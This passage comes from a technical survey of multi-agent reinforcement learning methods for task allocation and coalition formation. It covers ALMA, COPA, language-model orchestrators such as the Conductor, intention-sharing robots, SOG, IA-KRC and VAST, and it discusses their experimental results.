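Each subtask's reward must likewise depend only on local information, though Iqbal and colleagues require this only in states that the best policies would visit. A warehouse crew could turn its hose on the shed, but a well-trained one wouldn't, so that possibility doesn't violate the assumption. The assumption fails if fire spreads from the shed to the warehouse, or if both coalitions draw on one hydrant with too little water.

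The equation also treats the allocation as permanent, although the controller may change it a few steps later. A crew's estimate can then include rewards that arrive after the crew has left, which raises the question of how to credit an agent that the controller reassigns early.

### Tests in a burning city and in StarCraft

SaveTheCity takes place on a 16 × 16 grid with two to five agents and one more building than there are agents, so at least one building is always unassigned. Agents start near the centre and have to walk to their buildings. Each building starts on fire with probability 0.4 and can keep catching fire until the team has fully repaired it. The team succeeds if no building burns down. Of the three agent types, firefighters are best at putting out fires and builders are best at repairs. Generalists move twice as fast as the others and stop a fire from doing further damage,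 but can't finish either job alone. They also help teammates at the same building with the work those teammates are worse at. The controller is given no information about what each type is good at.

In the StarCraft tests, three to eight units defend a base against two or three enemy armies that attack and retreat independently. The team has to destroy every enemy without letting any into the base. The four settings use two pools of unit types, and in each the team has either as many units as the enemy or one fewer.

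Iqbal and colleagues compared ALMA with flat learners, which train one level of policies without a controller, and with the coach-based method COPA. They told COPA which entities belonged to which subtask and let its coach communicate as often as ALMA's controller. In SaveTheCity, neither COPA nor the flat learner reached a reasonable policy within ten million steps. In StarCraft, these methods matched ALMA only when the agents were Marines, Marauders and Medivacs and equaled the enemy in number, where the best success rates were around 75%. ALMA's lead was clearest when the agents were Stalkers and Zealots and were outnumbered, where the next best methods succeeded about 20% of the time.

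ALMA also benefits from masks and a separate reward for each subtask, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the controller. Comparing ALMA with hand-written allocation rules is a better test, because Iqbal and colleagues gave the agents under those rules the same masks and subtask training. In SaveTheCity, the rule sent each agent to the nearest building where its type was most useful. Teams using this rule learned quickly at first but levelled off below ALMA. In StarCraft, one rule matched units to each enemy army so that every battle was fair, and another did the same but considered only armies that were attacking. The better rule varied by setting, and ALMA beat both, though sometimes narrowly.

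In another experiment, the researchers took agents trained under a hand-written allocation rule, in the setting with outnumbered Stalkers and Zealots, and put ALMA's trained controller in charge of them without any retraining. Their success rate rose fourfold. The agents' skills hadn't changed, so the whole gain came from better allocation. They still lost more than half of their battles because their original success rate was roughly 10% or less. Training the controller and the agents together gave the best results. Agents that train under a controller get practice in the situations it puts them in, and the controller learns what those agents can handle.

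Removing the masks made ALMA much worse in both games. In REFIL's game of coloured agents, by contrast, training with the true groups made no significant difference. The groups there affected only an extra training term, and the agents still had to act on full lists. ALMA's agents never see the rest of the scene, in training or afterwards, so they don't have to learn to ignore it.

To test the independence assumption, Iqbal and colleagues trained the agents with the enemy armies as far apart as possible and then moved the armies closer together. Units fighting one army could now come under fire from another or bump into teammates. The flat learner, REFIL, got steadily worse as the armies approached. ALMA's performance held steady and improved slightly at medium distances, probably because its units had less distance to travel when they changed subtask. It fell only when the armies were so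 close that the subtasks were no longer separate. At least in this game, ALMA can therefore work well without the assumption holding exactly.

### A split and a merge in one battle

Iqbal and colleagues describe one StarCraft battle. The team's Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range, start in the centre, surrounded by three enemy armies. Two of the armies attack at once.

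| Time | Army 1 | Army 2 | Army 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | most of the team | one Zealot | one Zealot |
| Around step 40 | the rest of the team, nearly finished | the same Zealot | one Stalker, after the Zealot dies |
| Step 45 | defeated | the Zealot, now weak, and one Stalker | everyone else |
| After army 2 falls | defeated | defeated | all remaining units |

The controller splits the team unevenly from the first step. Most units attack army 1 together so they can concentrate their fire on single enemies, while a single Zealot holds off each of the other two armies to protect the base. When the Zealot facing army 3 dies, the controller sends a replacement before the main battle ends. Five steps later, army 1 is gone and the large coalition divides between the two remaining battles. Most of its units go to fight army 3, which is the largest, and one Stalker goes to help the weakened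 Zealot against army 2. When army 2 is defeated, the last two coalitions merge.

This is close to the cycle in the EC-POMDP, where a team splits to do its subtasks and reunites afterwards. However, the units do not form a grand coalition at the start, even though they stand together, because the controller immediately gives them different targets. The merge at the end also has a simpler cause than in that model, since only one subtask is left and the controller must send every unit to it.

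The rule that matched units to armies would have kept every battle fair. ALMA instead accepted two very unfair battles to win the third quickly and then use the survivors elsewhere. That plan makes sense only if the team can regroup. This one example, chosen as an illustration, can't show how often the controller plans this way, but it helps explain the advantage over the fixed rules.

### What the designer has to supply

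ALMA requires a designer to define the subtasks, specify which entities belong to each one, and write a reward function for each. This is easy when every building is a subtask, but much harder when jobs overlap or nobody knows in advance how best to divide the work. Iqbal and colleagues leave discovering subtasks and masks automatically to future work.

The controller also needs to see everything and to reach every agent at each decision. Both games suited this, since SaveTheCity is fully observable and the StarCraft tests hid little. Real fire crews might lose radio contact, or the controller might not know that a third fire has started. The agents can't make up for this, because the masks hide everything outside their subtasks, so a crew at the shed wouldn't react to a new fire across the street until the controller reassigned it.

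Teams without a controller also have difficulties. In *CTC*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built four StarCraft tasks in which the team loses if any one subtask fails. They tested nine methods, including QMIX and several that give agents different roles or skills, but not ALMA. None won a single test battle. Agents often completed their own subtask and then wandered nearby while their teammates lost elsewhere. In one task, agents trained with a method called RODE learned to catch a fleeing enemy, but the one that caught it then stayed idle and the team failed to defend its base.

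An extra reward, given partly for choosing attack actions at every step, helped in some cases. With it, the win rate of one method, GoMARL, peaked above 80% in one task but barely improved in the others. The designers had to tailor this reward to these battles. A controller like ALMA's, which reassigns agents every few steps, addresses wandering more directly, though nobody has shown that ALMA would win these battles.

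In some tasks, the effects of subtasks on one another are too important to ignore. A football team has one ball, so what happens on the left wing affects the penalty area. *Agent Allocation-Action Learning with Dynamic Heterogeneous Graph in Multi-Task Games* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to ALMA, represents these relations with a graph that is rebuilt at every step. Its nodes are the agents and the currently active subtasks. Edges connect subtasks that can run in parallel with each other, agents that are close to each other, and each agent with every active subtask. Attention networks pass information along each kind of edge, so both the allocation and the agents' actions can take account of other subtasks.

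In SaveTheCity, this method, DyHG-3A, did better than ALMA with 7, 20 and 40 agents. In the largest city, its success rate fell by about 18%, compared with about 25% for ALMA. The difference was greater in football, where its win rate was about 40% higher than ALMA's in one set of tests. Its designers attribute this to ALMA ignoring cooperation across subtasks. In their ablation tests, a version without separate levels for allocation and action did worst, so the graph doesn't make those levels unnecessary.

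DyHG-3A still depends on a designer to define its subtasks. In football, a hand-built behaviour tree contains 10 or 18 subtasks, such as defending the left corner, and specifies which run in sequence, in parallel or only under certain conditions. The method also drops ALMA's one-at-a-time assignment and gives each agent its highest-scoring subtask, so two agents with identical features would always get the same one.

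One-at-a-time assignment has been used in planning problems. In *ARMATA*, Youssef, Noureldin and Givigi (2026) use one network to divide areas among agents and plan the order in which each agent visits its areas, producing both step by step. They report solutions up to 20% better than those of industrial solvers, in seconds instead of hours. One of these solvers, CPLEX, can find the exact optimum given enough time and the full problem, so it presumably stopped early or solved a simplified version.

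### Orchestrators for language models

A designer can list burning buildings in advance, but listing the subtasks of an arbitrary programming problem is harder. Orchestrators, which are language models that direct other language models, therefore often write the subtasks as well as assign them. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small orchestrator, with seven billion parameters. The models it directed included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

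For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction in ordinary language, the number of the worker that should follow it, and an access list of earlier answers the worker may read. For a programming problem, for example, the Conductor might ask one model to devise an algorithm and another to read that answer and implement it. The access list serves much the same purpose as ALMA's mask. However, each step has only one worker, so the Conductor does not have to decide how many agents a subtask needs.

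A plan earns 0 if a program can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the final answer is right. The Conductor writes a group of plans for the same question, and training compares each plan's reward $r_k$ with the others:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes plans with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. If four plans receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their $A_k$ values are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. This method doesn't need a separate reward for each subtask, but every step in a plan gets the same credit, even steps that contributed nothing.

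When every model could use as much computation as it liked, the Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. The gap was wider when Nielsen and colleagues put all the models under the same tighter limits. These are the results, in per cent, on three benchmarks that the Conductor hadn't trained on:

| Benchmark | Best single worker | Conductor | Recursive Conductor |
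|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 46.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 |

The Conductor used about three steps per question, so it had more calls than a single model answering once. Extra calls alone don't explain its lead, because in a separate comparison it also beat each worker when that worker revised its own answer up to five times. A smaller Conductor with three billion parameters learned to choose the same workers as the larger one but got worse results, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its less effective instructions. An orchestrator of language models therefore has to describe the subtasks well in addition to allocating them well.

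The ordinary Conductor writes its plan before any worker starts and can't change it. The recursive version can assign a step to itself, in which it reads its earlier plan and the latest answer, then either writes a new plan or stops. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, the new plans used Claude and Gemini more. But the gains from revision were small. One percentage point on GPQA Diamond is about two questions out of 198.

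*AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revises its team of agents as part of its normal procedure. An orchestrator with three billion parameters solves programming problems using specialists such as planners, coders and testers. The specialists are all copies of GPT-4o-mini with different prompts, so the orchestrator chooses roles rather than models. It estimates how hard the problem is and generates a layered graph of agents. Agents in the same layer work in parallel, and each can read the output of chosen agents in earlier layers. A tester then runs the program. If the program fails, the orchestrator reads the error and generates a new graph, which may have more agents. It gets at most two attempts.

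The orchestrator first learned to write valid graphs from 4,500 examples and then trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward depends on how far the program gets, from 0.6 if it doesn't compile to 1.5 if it passes every test. A further term favours sparse graphs and penalises those with more than 4, 7 or 10 agents for easy, medium and hard problems respectively. These are the percentages of problems solved:

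| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini alone | Best rival team | AgentConductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.3 | 51.3 | 58.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 44.9 | 46.3 |
| CodeContests | 18.6 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| HumanEval | 87.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| MBPP | 73.5 | 94.1 | 95.1 |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentConductor beat its best rival, MetaGPT, by 14.6 percentage points on APPS, but the lead in their own figures is 7.5 points. They appear to have confused a relative gain with an absolute one, because AgentConductor solved 14.6% more problems than MetaGPT. On the other four benchmarks, its lead is 1.4 points or less. AgentConductor also used the fewest tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) of the eight systems whose token use they compared on APPS, but they left out MetaGPT.

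Reinforcement learning made a large difference to the orchestrator. With only the 4,500 examples, it solved 29.8% of the APPS problems, and just over half of its graphs were valid. Without the examples, only 15% were valid. Removing the reward for sparse graphs lowered the APPS score from 58.8% to 52.6%, so limiting the size of the team seems to have improved its answers as well as its efficiency.

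Neither of these orchestrators trains its workers. This may limit what they can achieve, since ALMA got its best results by training both levels together. But fixed workers make it easy to change the team. After some extra training on random subsets of workers, the Conductor performed well with only open models and matched its earlier performance with only closed ones.

Companies have started to sell systems of this kind. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, announced in June 2026, builds on the Conductor and decides for each request whether to answer directly or assemble a team. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), it comes in a fast version and a slower one that draws on a larger pool of workers. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, creating a sub-agent is one of the orchestrator's learned actions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through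 Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives reported maximums of 100 sub-agents for K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6.

Running more agents at once doesn't necessarily finish a task sooner. *SwarmBench* (2026) compares how many sub-agents an orchestrator runs at once with how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided repeated work and unnecessary waiting.

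Training methods have also become better at identifying which decision affected the reward. *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes one part of a plan, such as an agent's role or whose output it reads, and compares the rewards with and without the change. It assigns the resulting credit only to the text of the changed part.

Newer orchestrators revise their plans more often than the Conductor or AgentConductor. The one in *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) sets a milestone, delegates the work and plans again after seeing the results. This is closer to ALMA's regular reallocation, except that the interval depends on progress instead of a fixed number of steps. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), sub-agents can ask the orchestrator for changes mid-job without losing their work. This raised the success rate by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative. The requests also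 serve as training data, because each one reveals a fault in an earlier decision.

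## Coalitions among agents that see only part of the scene

A controller like ALMA's sees when the warehouse has four crews and the shed has none, but a crew that sees only its own street has to choose where to go without knowing what the others have found. In Li and colleagues' model, the grand coalition splits as the team identifies subtasks, but crews with limited sight identify them at different times, and some never learn of a fire.

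Take the four crews again, with a warehouse that needs three and a shed that needs one. Limited sight can cause three failures:

- **Too many crews go to one fire.** All four come by different streets and reach the shed first. Each sees a fire with nobody at it and turns in, and the warehouse keeps burning.
- **Too few crews arrive at another.** Crews 1 and 2 find the warehouse while crews 3 and 4 find the shed. Everyone is busy, and nobody knows that moving one crew would save both buildings.
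- **A crew waits for partners who never come.** Crew 1 reaches the warehouse alone and can't tell whether the others are round the corner or across town.

How long crew 1 should wait depends on what the others will do. If each of the other three turns up independently with probability $q$, then at least two arrive with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which is 78% for $q = 0.7$ but only 22% for $q = 0.3$. The value of $q$ itself depends on how long the others decide to stay. If every crew gives up after a few minutes, three crews can visit the warehouse one after another without ever being there together. Crews may also fail to notice when another leaves. If one of three crews drives off behind the smoke, the other two may go on hosing a fire they can no longer put out.

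Agents might try to infer the task allocation from their teammates' behaviour. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) describes an earlier method by Wu and colleagues that picks the most probable allocation given all the agents' past states and actions. The method relies on observing every action, so it fails when a collaborator is out of sight, which is when agents most need to infer the allocation.

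A time limit on offers keeps agents from waiting indefinitely for partners. *AssemblyGrid v1* (Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt, 2026) uses one in a simulated factory where fixed robots form coalitions of up to four neighbours for one operation at a time. A robot offers to support a particular operation with a particular set of partners, and work starts only when all of them have made the same offer and the operation is feasible. An offer lapses after four time steps, even if the robot repeats it. Each robot sees what fraction of the required partners have signed up, but not which ones, and it may switch to another operation after one step. Once work starts, the partners are committed until the operation ends.

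### Failures that the score hides

In one test in *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) counted failed lifts in a foraging game where some food takes several agents to lift. With two agents and partial observability, three learning methods earned almost the same return, between 0.981 and 0.990. But agents that each learned alone had about half as many failed lifts as the others and collected food about 20% faster.

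In a second game, agents choose among scattered tasks. If several clash by choosing the same one, the nearest keeps it and the rest lose a step. The researchers found 121 pairs of methods whose returns differed by at most 1%, and in 31 of those pairs one method had at least twice as many clashes as the other. Penalising clashes during training reduced them by 4% to 22%, depending on the method, while the return changed by less than 0.4%.

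The return barely moved partly because a clash in this game delays the losing agent by only one step before it chooses again. A fire crew that found the shed already taken would have wasted a drive across town. A low number of clashes also doesn't prove good coordination. In one warehouse test, the team whose robots got in each other's way least delivered only 0.12 shelves per episode, compared with 2.7 for a team that collided more.

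### A coach with a view of everything

Agents can also pass on what they see, but information travels slowly through a chain of neighbours. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition*, point out that if an agent leaves the team, word of it takes one step per link to reach the last teammate in the chain. Their method, COPA, adds a coach that sees the whole scene. Every $T$ steps, the coach computes a strategy for each player, in the form of a short list of numbers. Each player chooses its own actions based on what it has seen and the latest strategy it has received.

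Nothing in this set-up forces a player to take any notice of its strategy, so COPA trains for that separately. A second network looks at what a player saw and did after receiving a strategy, and tries to work out which strategy it was. Training rewards the coach when this guess is right:

$$I(z^a_t;\, \zeta^a_t, s_t) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(z^a_t \mid \zeta^a_t, s_t)\bigr] + H(z^a_t \mid s_t)$$

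Here $z^a_t$ is the strategy for player $a$, $\zeta^a_t$ is what the player sees and does until the next strategy is due, $s_t$ is the state, and $q$ is the guessing network. The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the strategy. It is hard to compute, so training raises the right side, which can never exceed it. Raising the entropy $H$ encourages variety in the strategies.

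At each interval, the coach compares a player's new strategy with the one the player already has, and sends the new one only if the distance between them reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer messages. Liu and colleagues prove that if the learned values are close to the true ones and don't change abruptly with the strategy, the resulting loss in value is bounded. The bound grows with the threshold and the number of agents.

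They tested COPA in a game where agents carry resources home and intercept an occasional invader. Agents differ in speed and in which resources they collect well, and see only a small area around themselves. Training used two to four agents. The tests used five, six, or a team that gained or lost a member every 8 to 12 steps. In this table, 100% would mean sending global information to every agent at every step:

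| Method | Global information | Return, five agents | Return, changing team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention QMIX, local view | none | 96.9 | 66.2 |
| Attention QMIX, full view every fourth step | 25% | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Attention QMIX, full view | 100% | 157.4 | 114.3 |
| COPA, no threshold | 25% | 175.6 | 124.9 |
| COPA, rising thresholds | 13% | 168.8 | 120.0 |
| | 8% | 149.3 | 104.7 |
| | 4% | 109.4 | 80.6 |

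Performance held up well down to 13%, where COPA lost about 4% of its return and still beat agents that always saw everything. Showing agents the full scene every fourth step barely helped, so the benefit seems to come more from the coach's instructions than from the extra information. Sending strategies every two steps worked less well than every four, perhaps because players had less time to carry them out.

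In a firefighting game on a 10 × 10 grid of buildings, players with a full view did worse than players with a partial view. Liu and colleagues suspect that the full view makes learning harder. COPA did better than both, even when it used messages only 15% of the time.

Their StarCraft results are weaker. With units scattered in two to four groups and a short sight range, COPA won 26% of battles between teams of Stalkers and Zealots, compared with 13% for REFIL. When the coach sent messages 4% of the time, the win rate fell to 14%, hardly better than with no coach, though Liu and colleagues describe performance at that rate as still strong.

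The threshold reduces the number of messages, but the coach must still observe the whole scene at every interval to decide whether to send one. Neither the resource game nor the firefighting game has a job that needs several agents at once, since a single robot can put out any of the fires, given time. These two tests show that a coach helps agents divide up the work, but not whether it can bring several agents together for one job, such as the three crews needed at the warehouse.

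### Robots that share their plans

*Learning Policies for Dynamic Coalition Formation in Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Bezerra, dos Santos and Park, 2024) focuses on coalitions among robots that see only part of the scene, and it does not use a coach. Its example is a fleet of fire engines that has lost its communication network and must decide locally which fires to fight.

The robots are identical and move on a walled grid. Each task has a level $l$ from 1 to 3, equal to the number of robots needed to complete it. Once that many robots are next to the task, they complete it in one step and it disappears. The whole team then receives $l^2$ points, so a level-3 task is worth 9 points and three level-1 tasks are worth 3 in total. If the reward were $l$ instead, easy tasks would yield as many points per robot as hard ones, and the robots would have little reason to gather for the hard ones.

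In some tests, new tasks appear at random, with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.04. In others, a new task of the same level appears elsewhere as soon as one is finished. The standard test has ten robots on a 20 × 20 grid. It starts with four tasks of level 1, three of level 2 and three of level 3, all in one randomly chosen quarter of the grid. Doing all ten tasks at once would take 19 robots, so the team has to choose among them. A second version has 40 robots and four times as many tasks, spread over the whole grid.

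A robot sees tasks and other robots up to five cells away and exchanges messages up to eight cells away. At each time step it does the following:

1. Its policy picks the location of a task within view. If no task is in view, it may pick any location within communication range.
2. A standard path-finding program plans the shortest route there that avoids collisions.
3. The robot sends this route to its neighbours as an intention map, a grid on which the planned cells are marked, with weights that change along the route.
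4. It moves one cell, looks again, and may choose a different task.

The intention maps address all three failures. A robot that sees three routes converging on a level-2 task can go elsewhere, and one waiting at a level-3 task can tell whether other robots are on the way. The fourth step lets a robot act on this information immediately. In the earlier methods that Bezerra and colleagues built on, a robot reconsidered only after arriving, so three robots heading for a task that other robots had just finished would all complete the trip.

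The choice of locations has a drawback in mixed scenes, because an agent with a task in view may only choose among tasks in view. Suppose crew 4 can see the shed, and a neighbour's route shows that the neighbour is heading for a warehouse seven cells from crew 4. Crew 4 can't choose the warehouse, although it could follow its neighbour there if it saw no fire.

The policy is a convolutional network, the kind used for images. It takes separate grids for robots, obstacles, tasks of each level, and neighbours' intentions. Each grid stays the same size however many things are on it, so the network can handle a changing number of them without attention over entities. The robots share one set of weights and train with MAPPO, a method whose critic receives the full state. Training took four million steps, and up to 68 hours for the larger team, but a trained robot needs about two milliseconds to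 decide.

### Comparison with a market

The main baseline was PCFA, a market-based method in which robots negotiate over who joins which task. Such methods usually need many rounds of messages to reach agreement. Bezerra and colleagues adapted PCFA to limited sight and communication and reran the whole negotiation at every step, which uses more messages than the original.

The learned policy scored higher in all ten settings, which combined the two layouts with five ways of generating tasks. Each average covered 480 episodes from five training runs. PCFA's score fell as tasks appeared more often, and the researchers conclude that it had trouble prioritizing among tasks of different levels.

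Part of that trouble may come from the way they adapted PCFA. They gave a task of level $l$ the value $l^2 e^{-2d}$, where $d$ is the delay between its appearance and the start of work. If $d$ is measured in steps, a level-3 task that takes two steps longer to start is worth $9e^{-4} \approx 0.16$ of a level-1 task. With the learning method's own discount factor of 0.95, it would be worth about 8.1 times as much as a level-1 task. Such a steep penalty would send robots to the nearest tasks, and more frequent tasks would mean more small jobs nearby to distract them. A version of PCFA with a gentler penalty would have made the comparison fairer. The learned policy also had the advantage of being trained separately for each setting.

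The comparisons with simpler versions of the learning method are more informative:

| Version | Chooses a task location | Shares intentions | Revises before arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model II | yes | no | no |
| Model III | yes | yes | no |
| Full model | yes | yes | yes |

Model II did worse than both of the others, so sharing intentions helped even when robots couldn't revise their plans on the way. Revision helped most when tasks appeared fastest. No version had revision without sharing, so these tests don't show how much the messages add once robots can revise. Robots that reconsider at every step can already see teammates within five cells, and they might coordinate fairly well just by watching where those teammates go.

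Another version, model I, chose a neighbouring cell to move to instead of a task location. It did about as well as the full model when tasks appeared at random across the whole grid, which suggests that this setting required little planning. It fell behind when a new task replaced each finished one.

Revising task choices at every opportunity could easily break up coalitions. Two robots might wait at a level-3 task while a third heads towards them, turns aside for something closer, then turns back. Bezerra and colleagues set no penalty or minimum commitment to prevent this. The robots learned how often to change task during training, and the average reward rose as they learned.

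### More robots and other tasks

The researchers trained robots on a 10 × 10 grid, then tested larger teams on larger grids without retraining, keeping the number of robots and tasks per cell the same. Total reward grew in proportion to the number of robots, up to 1,000. This is a good result, but less surprising than it sounds, because each robot responds only to things within eight cells, and at constant density its surroundings look much the same on a large grid as on a small one. Adding robots without enlarging the grid would be a harder test, because more of them would compete for each task.

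Nine settings in three categories covered other mixes of tasks. The easy ones ranged from fifteen level-1 tasks to five each of levels 1 and 2, the medium ones mixed all three levels, and the hard ones had no level-1 tasks. Each policy's score was its reward divided by that of a policy trained specifically for the setting. A policy trained on all three categories came close to the setting-specific policies throughout, and did better and more consistently than policies trained on one category. One set of weights can therefore handle both tasks for one agent and tasks for three. But because this policy was trained on every category, its high scores aren't evidence that it would perform well on an unfamiliar mix.

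The task model also leaves out much of what makes coalitions hard to keep together. A full coalition finishes its task in one step, so no robot has to stay while others work, and none can ruin a half-finished job by leaving. A task like the warehouse fire, which needs three crews for four hours, would test whether robots that can revise their choices at every step stay together long enough to finish. Bezerra and colleagues plan to try physical robots, where sensor noise and message delays could matter a great deal.

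### Groups with an elected conductor

*Self-Organized Group for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Lou et al., NeurIPS 2022) replaces the permanent coach with temporary ones. In its motivating example, three agents must press three buttons at the same moment. The outer two buttons are ten metres apart, the third is halfway between them, and each agent can see six metres. The agents at the outer buttons can't see each other, but the one in the middle sees both and can tell each what the other is doing.

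In SOG, some agents become conductors every $T$ steps, normally four. Each conductor invites all the agents it can see. An agent with several invitations accepts one at random, and an agent with none becomes a group of one. Followers send their conductor a message of about three numbers that summarises what they see. Training shapes the message to help predict what the agent will see and do next and to leave out other information. The conductor averages the messages, including its own, and sends the average to every member of the group.

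Between elections, an agent that loses sight of its conductor becomes a group of one. The other agents remain assigned to their conductor but receive nothing from it. Each agent's policy uses the group's average on the step when groups form and the agent's own summary for the next three steps.

In the simplest election, each agent becomes a conductor with a fixed probability. This needs no central authority, but a small team can end up with no conductor. If each of four crews has a one-in-four chance, this happens 32% of the time, and all four are then on their own until the next election. Shao and colleagues also tried choosing conductors that differ from one another, and learning which choices lead to the highest reward. Both methods need a central authority to run the election.

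Every member receives the same average, so a conductor can't use it to send three crews to the warehouse and one to the shed. Members can divide the work only by acting on what each of them sees. COPA's coach, by contrast, sends each player its own strategy. SOG's groups suit situations where members should act together, and Shao and colleagues report that their units in StarCraft learned to gather and concentrate fire on the same enemies.

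The predator-prey tests come closest to linking groups with coalitions. Catching a prey takes three predators, and the tests had five or six. The average return was 9.9 when the expected number of groups was two, compared with about 7.4 when it was one or four. That fits the idea that two groups of about three suit the task, but returns varied between runs by more than three points at both the two-group and four-group settings. Elections every two or four steps gave returns of 10.0 and 9.9, and elections every ten steps gave 7.5.

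The researchers trained StarCraft teams with a short sight range and then extended it. SOG's performance stayed about the same, while the other methods got much worse.

### Leaders chosen by who can reach them

Seeing a teammate doesn't mean being able to help it. A crew may have a clear view of another across a canal with no bridge, while a closer partner is hidden behind a building. Cheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware K-Step Reachable Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore form groups according to how hard it is for agents to reach each other. Their method, IA-KRC, adds up a cost over the cells $x$ on the best route between two agents:

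$$d = \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{route}} \bigl[\,1 + I(x)\,\bigr]$$

The interference $I(x)$ is the danger that enemies pose at cell $x$. It decreases with distance from each enemy and is greater in the direction where a small network predicts that enemy will attack. Two agents can communicate if $d$ is at most $K$, which is normally 9. For fire crews, burning streets could take the place of enemies. A crew could then communicate with a partner eight cells away along clear roads ($d = 8$), but not with one six cells away through streets where $I = 0.75$ ($d = 10.5$).

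The agents with the most teammates in reach become leaders (three in the standard setting). Every other agent joins the smallest group whose leader it can reach, or stays alone if it can reach no leader. To keep the distances current, the method stores walls, doors and interference in separate layers of a map, since these change at different speeds. When something changes, the method updates the affected layer and recalculates only the distances nearby. Cheng and colleagues give no fixed interval for new elections, so it is less clear than in SOG how long a group lasts.

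In battles of 12 against 12 on a map full of obstacles, agents had nobody to communicate with 0.6% of the time under IA-KRC, 21% under SOG with random conductors and 20% under SOG with learned ones. Isolated units tended to die first, and the rest of the team was then outnumbered and lost. In matches where both sides kept learning, IA-KRC won between 63% and 88% of battles against seven rivals, and some of the remaining battles ended in draws.

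IA-KRC's win rate against SOG on this map was 84%. It fell to 75% without the interference term, and to 66% when straight-line distance replaced route distance. Extending the reach to $K = 12$ also lowered it, to 74%. On an ordinary map with no obstacles, CommFormer, which learns its communication links directly, did better than IA-KRC but took more than four times as long to train.

The preference for small groups keeps communication balanced, but it would be a poor way to assign work. If two of the four crews are leaders and everyone is in reach, the two followers join different groups, and this two-and-two split saves the shed but loses the warehouse. The crews could still fight the fires three and one, but one crew would then be working with the other group while getting its messages from its own group's leader.

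### Knowledge, messages and speed

The four methods differ most in who needs to know what:

| Method | What agents must know | When messages pass | When instructions or groups can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Players know their surroundings and latest strategy; the coach sees everything | At most every four steps | Every four steps |
| Bezerra and colleagues | Tasks and robots within five cells, plans of robots within eight | Every step | No groups; each robot can change task every step |
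| SOG, random election | Their surroundings and the group's average message | Every four steps | Every four steps |
| IA-KRC | Their surroundings and their leader's messages; the election uses every agent's position | No fixed interval given | At each new election |

IA-KRC relies on some team-wide information. An agent can count its own reachable teammates, but finding the three highest counts requires comparing the whole team, and joining the smallest group requires knowing the size of every group. Only SOG with random elections and the method of Bezerra and colleagues work without anything that sees or compares all the agents.

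A coalition can also change faster than the group around it, because it depends on what agents are doing. Suppose a fire breaks out in a school one step after the latest round of messages. With COPA or SOG, a crew that sees the school can turn towards it at once, but crews elsewhere receive no message for another three steps. If the first crew was one of three at the warehouse, its partners may spend those steps on a fire they can't put out. With shared intentions, nearby crews learn of its new route on the next step, and any within five cells of the school can follow. Crews more than eight cells away hear nothing directly, however long they wait, whereas COPA's coach could redirect them wherever they are.

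A fixed interval is a compromise between sending messages nobody needs and sending them too late. In *s^3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) let agents learn how long to work alone and when to share findings or read their teammates' messages, with no preset roles. The agents took up complementary roles, and the behaviour carried over to larger teams.

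## Groups inferred from learned values and behaviour

When the subtasks are unknown, an algorithm can't assign agents to them, but it can group agents by what they learn. During training, it learns how much each agent's estimate contributes to the team's value and how each agent tends to behave. Several methods use this information to sort agents into groups, then give each group its own value or network weights.

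### Sub-teams that share one input

QMIX's mixing network has one input per agent. Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *VAST*, argue that this becomes a bottleneck in large teams, because the network has to work out from a single reward how dozens of inputs matter. VAST shortens the list by putting agents into sub-teams. With $N$ agents and a chosen ratio $\eta$, there are up to $K = \lceil \eta N \rceil$ sub-teams, so 16 agents with a ratio of 1/4 form at most four. The team's value is

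$$Q_{tot} = \Psi(Q_{G_1}, \dots, Q_{G_K}), \qquad Q_{G_k} = \sum_{i \in G_k} Q_i$$

The function $\Psi$ can be VDN's sum, QMIX's mixing network or QTRAN, a more flexible alternative that Phan and colleagues used in most tests.

An assignment rule places every agent in a sub-team at every time step, so sub-teams can change during an episode. Sub-teams affect only training, because an agent's policy does not depend on its sub-team. VAST adds the estimates within each sub-team before mixing the sums with $\Psi$, so a small change in one member's estimate has the same effect on $Q_{tot}$ as an equal change in any other member's. If $\Psi$ is also a sum, the division into sub-teams has no effect, because the total is the same however the terms are grouped.

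Phan and colleagues tested VAST on robots that deliver orders in a warehouse, on battles between two equal armies, and on a one-step game in which each agent picks a number from 0 to 9, aiming for a sum of about 445. With only four robots, plain QTRAN learned slightly faster than VAST. With 16 robots, 80 fighters or 800 agents in the number game, VAST did better than QMIX, QTRAN and agents that learned alone, over 30 runs of each.

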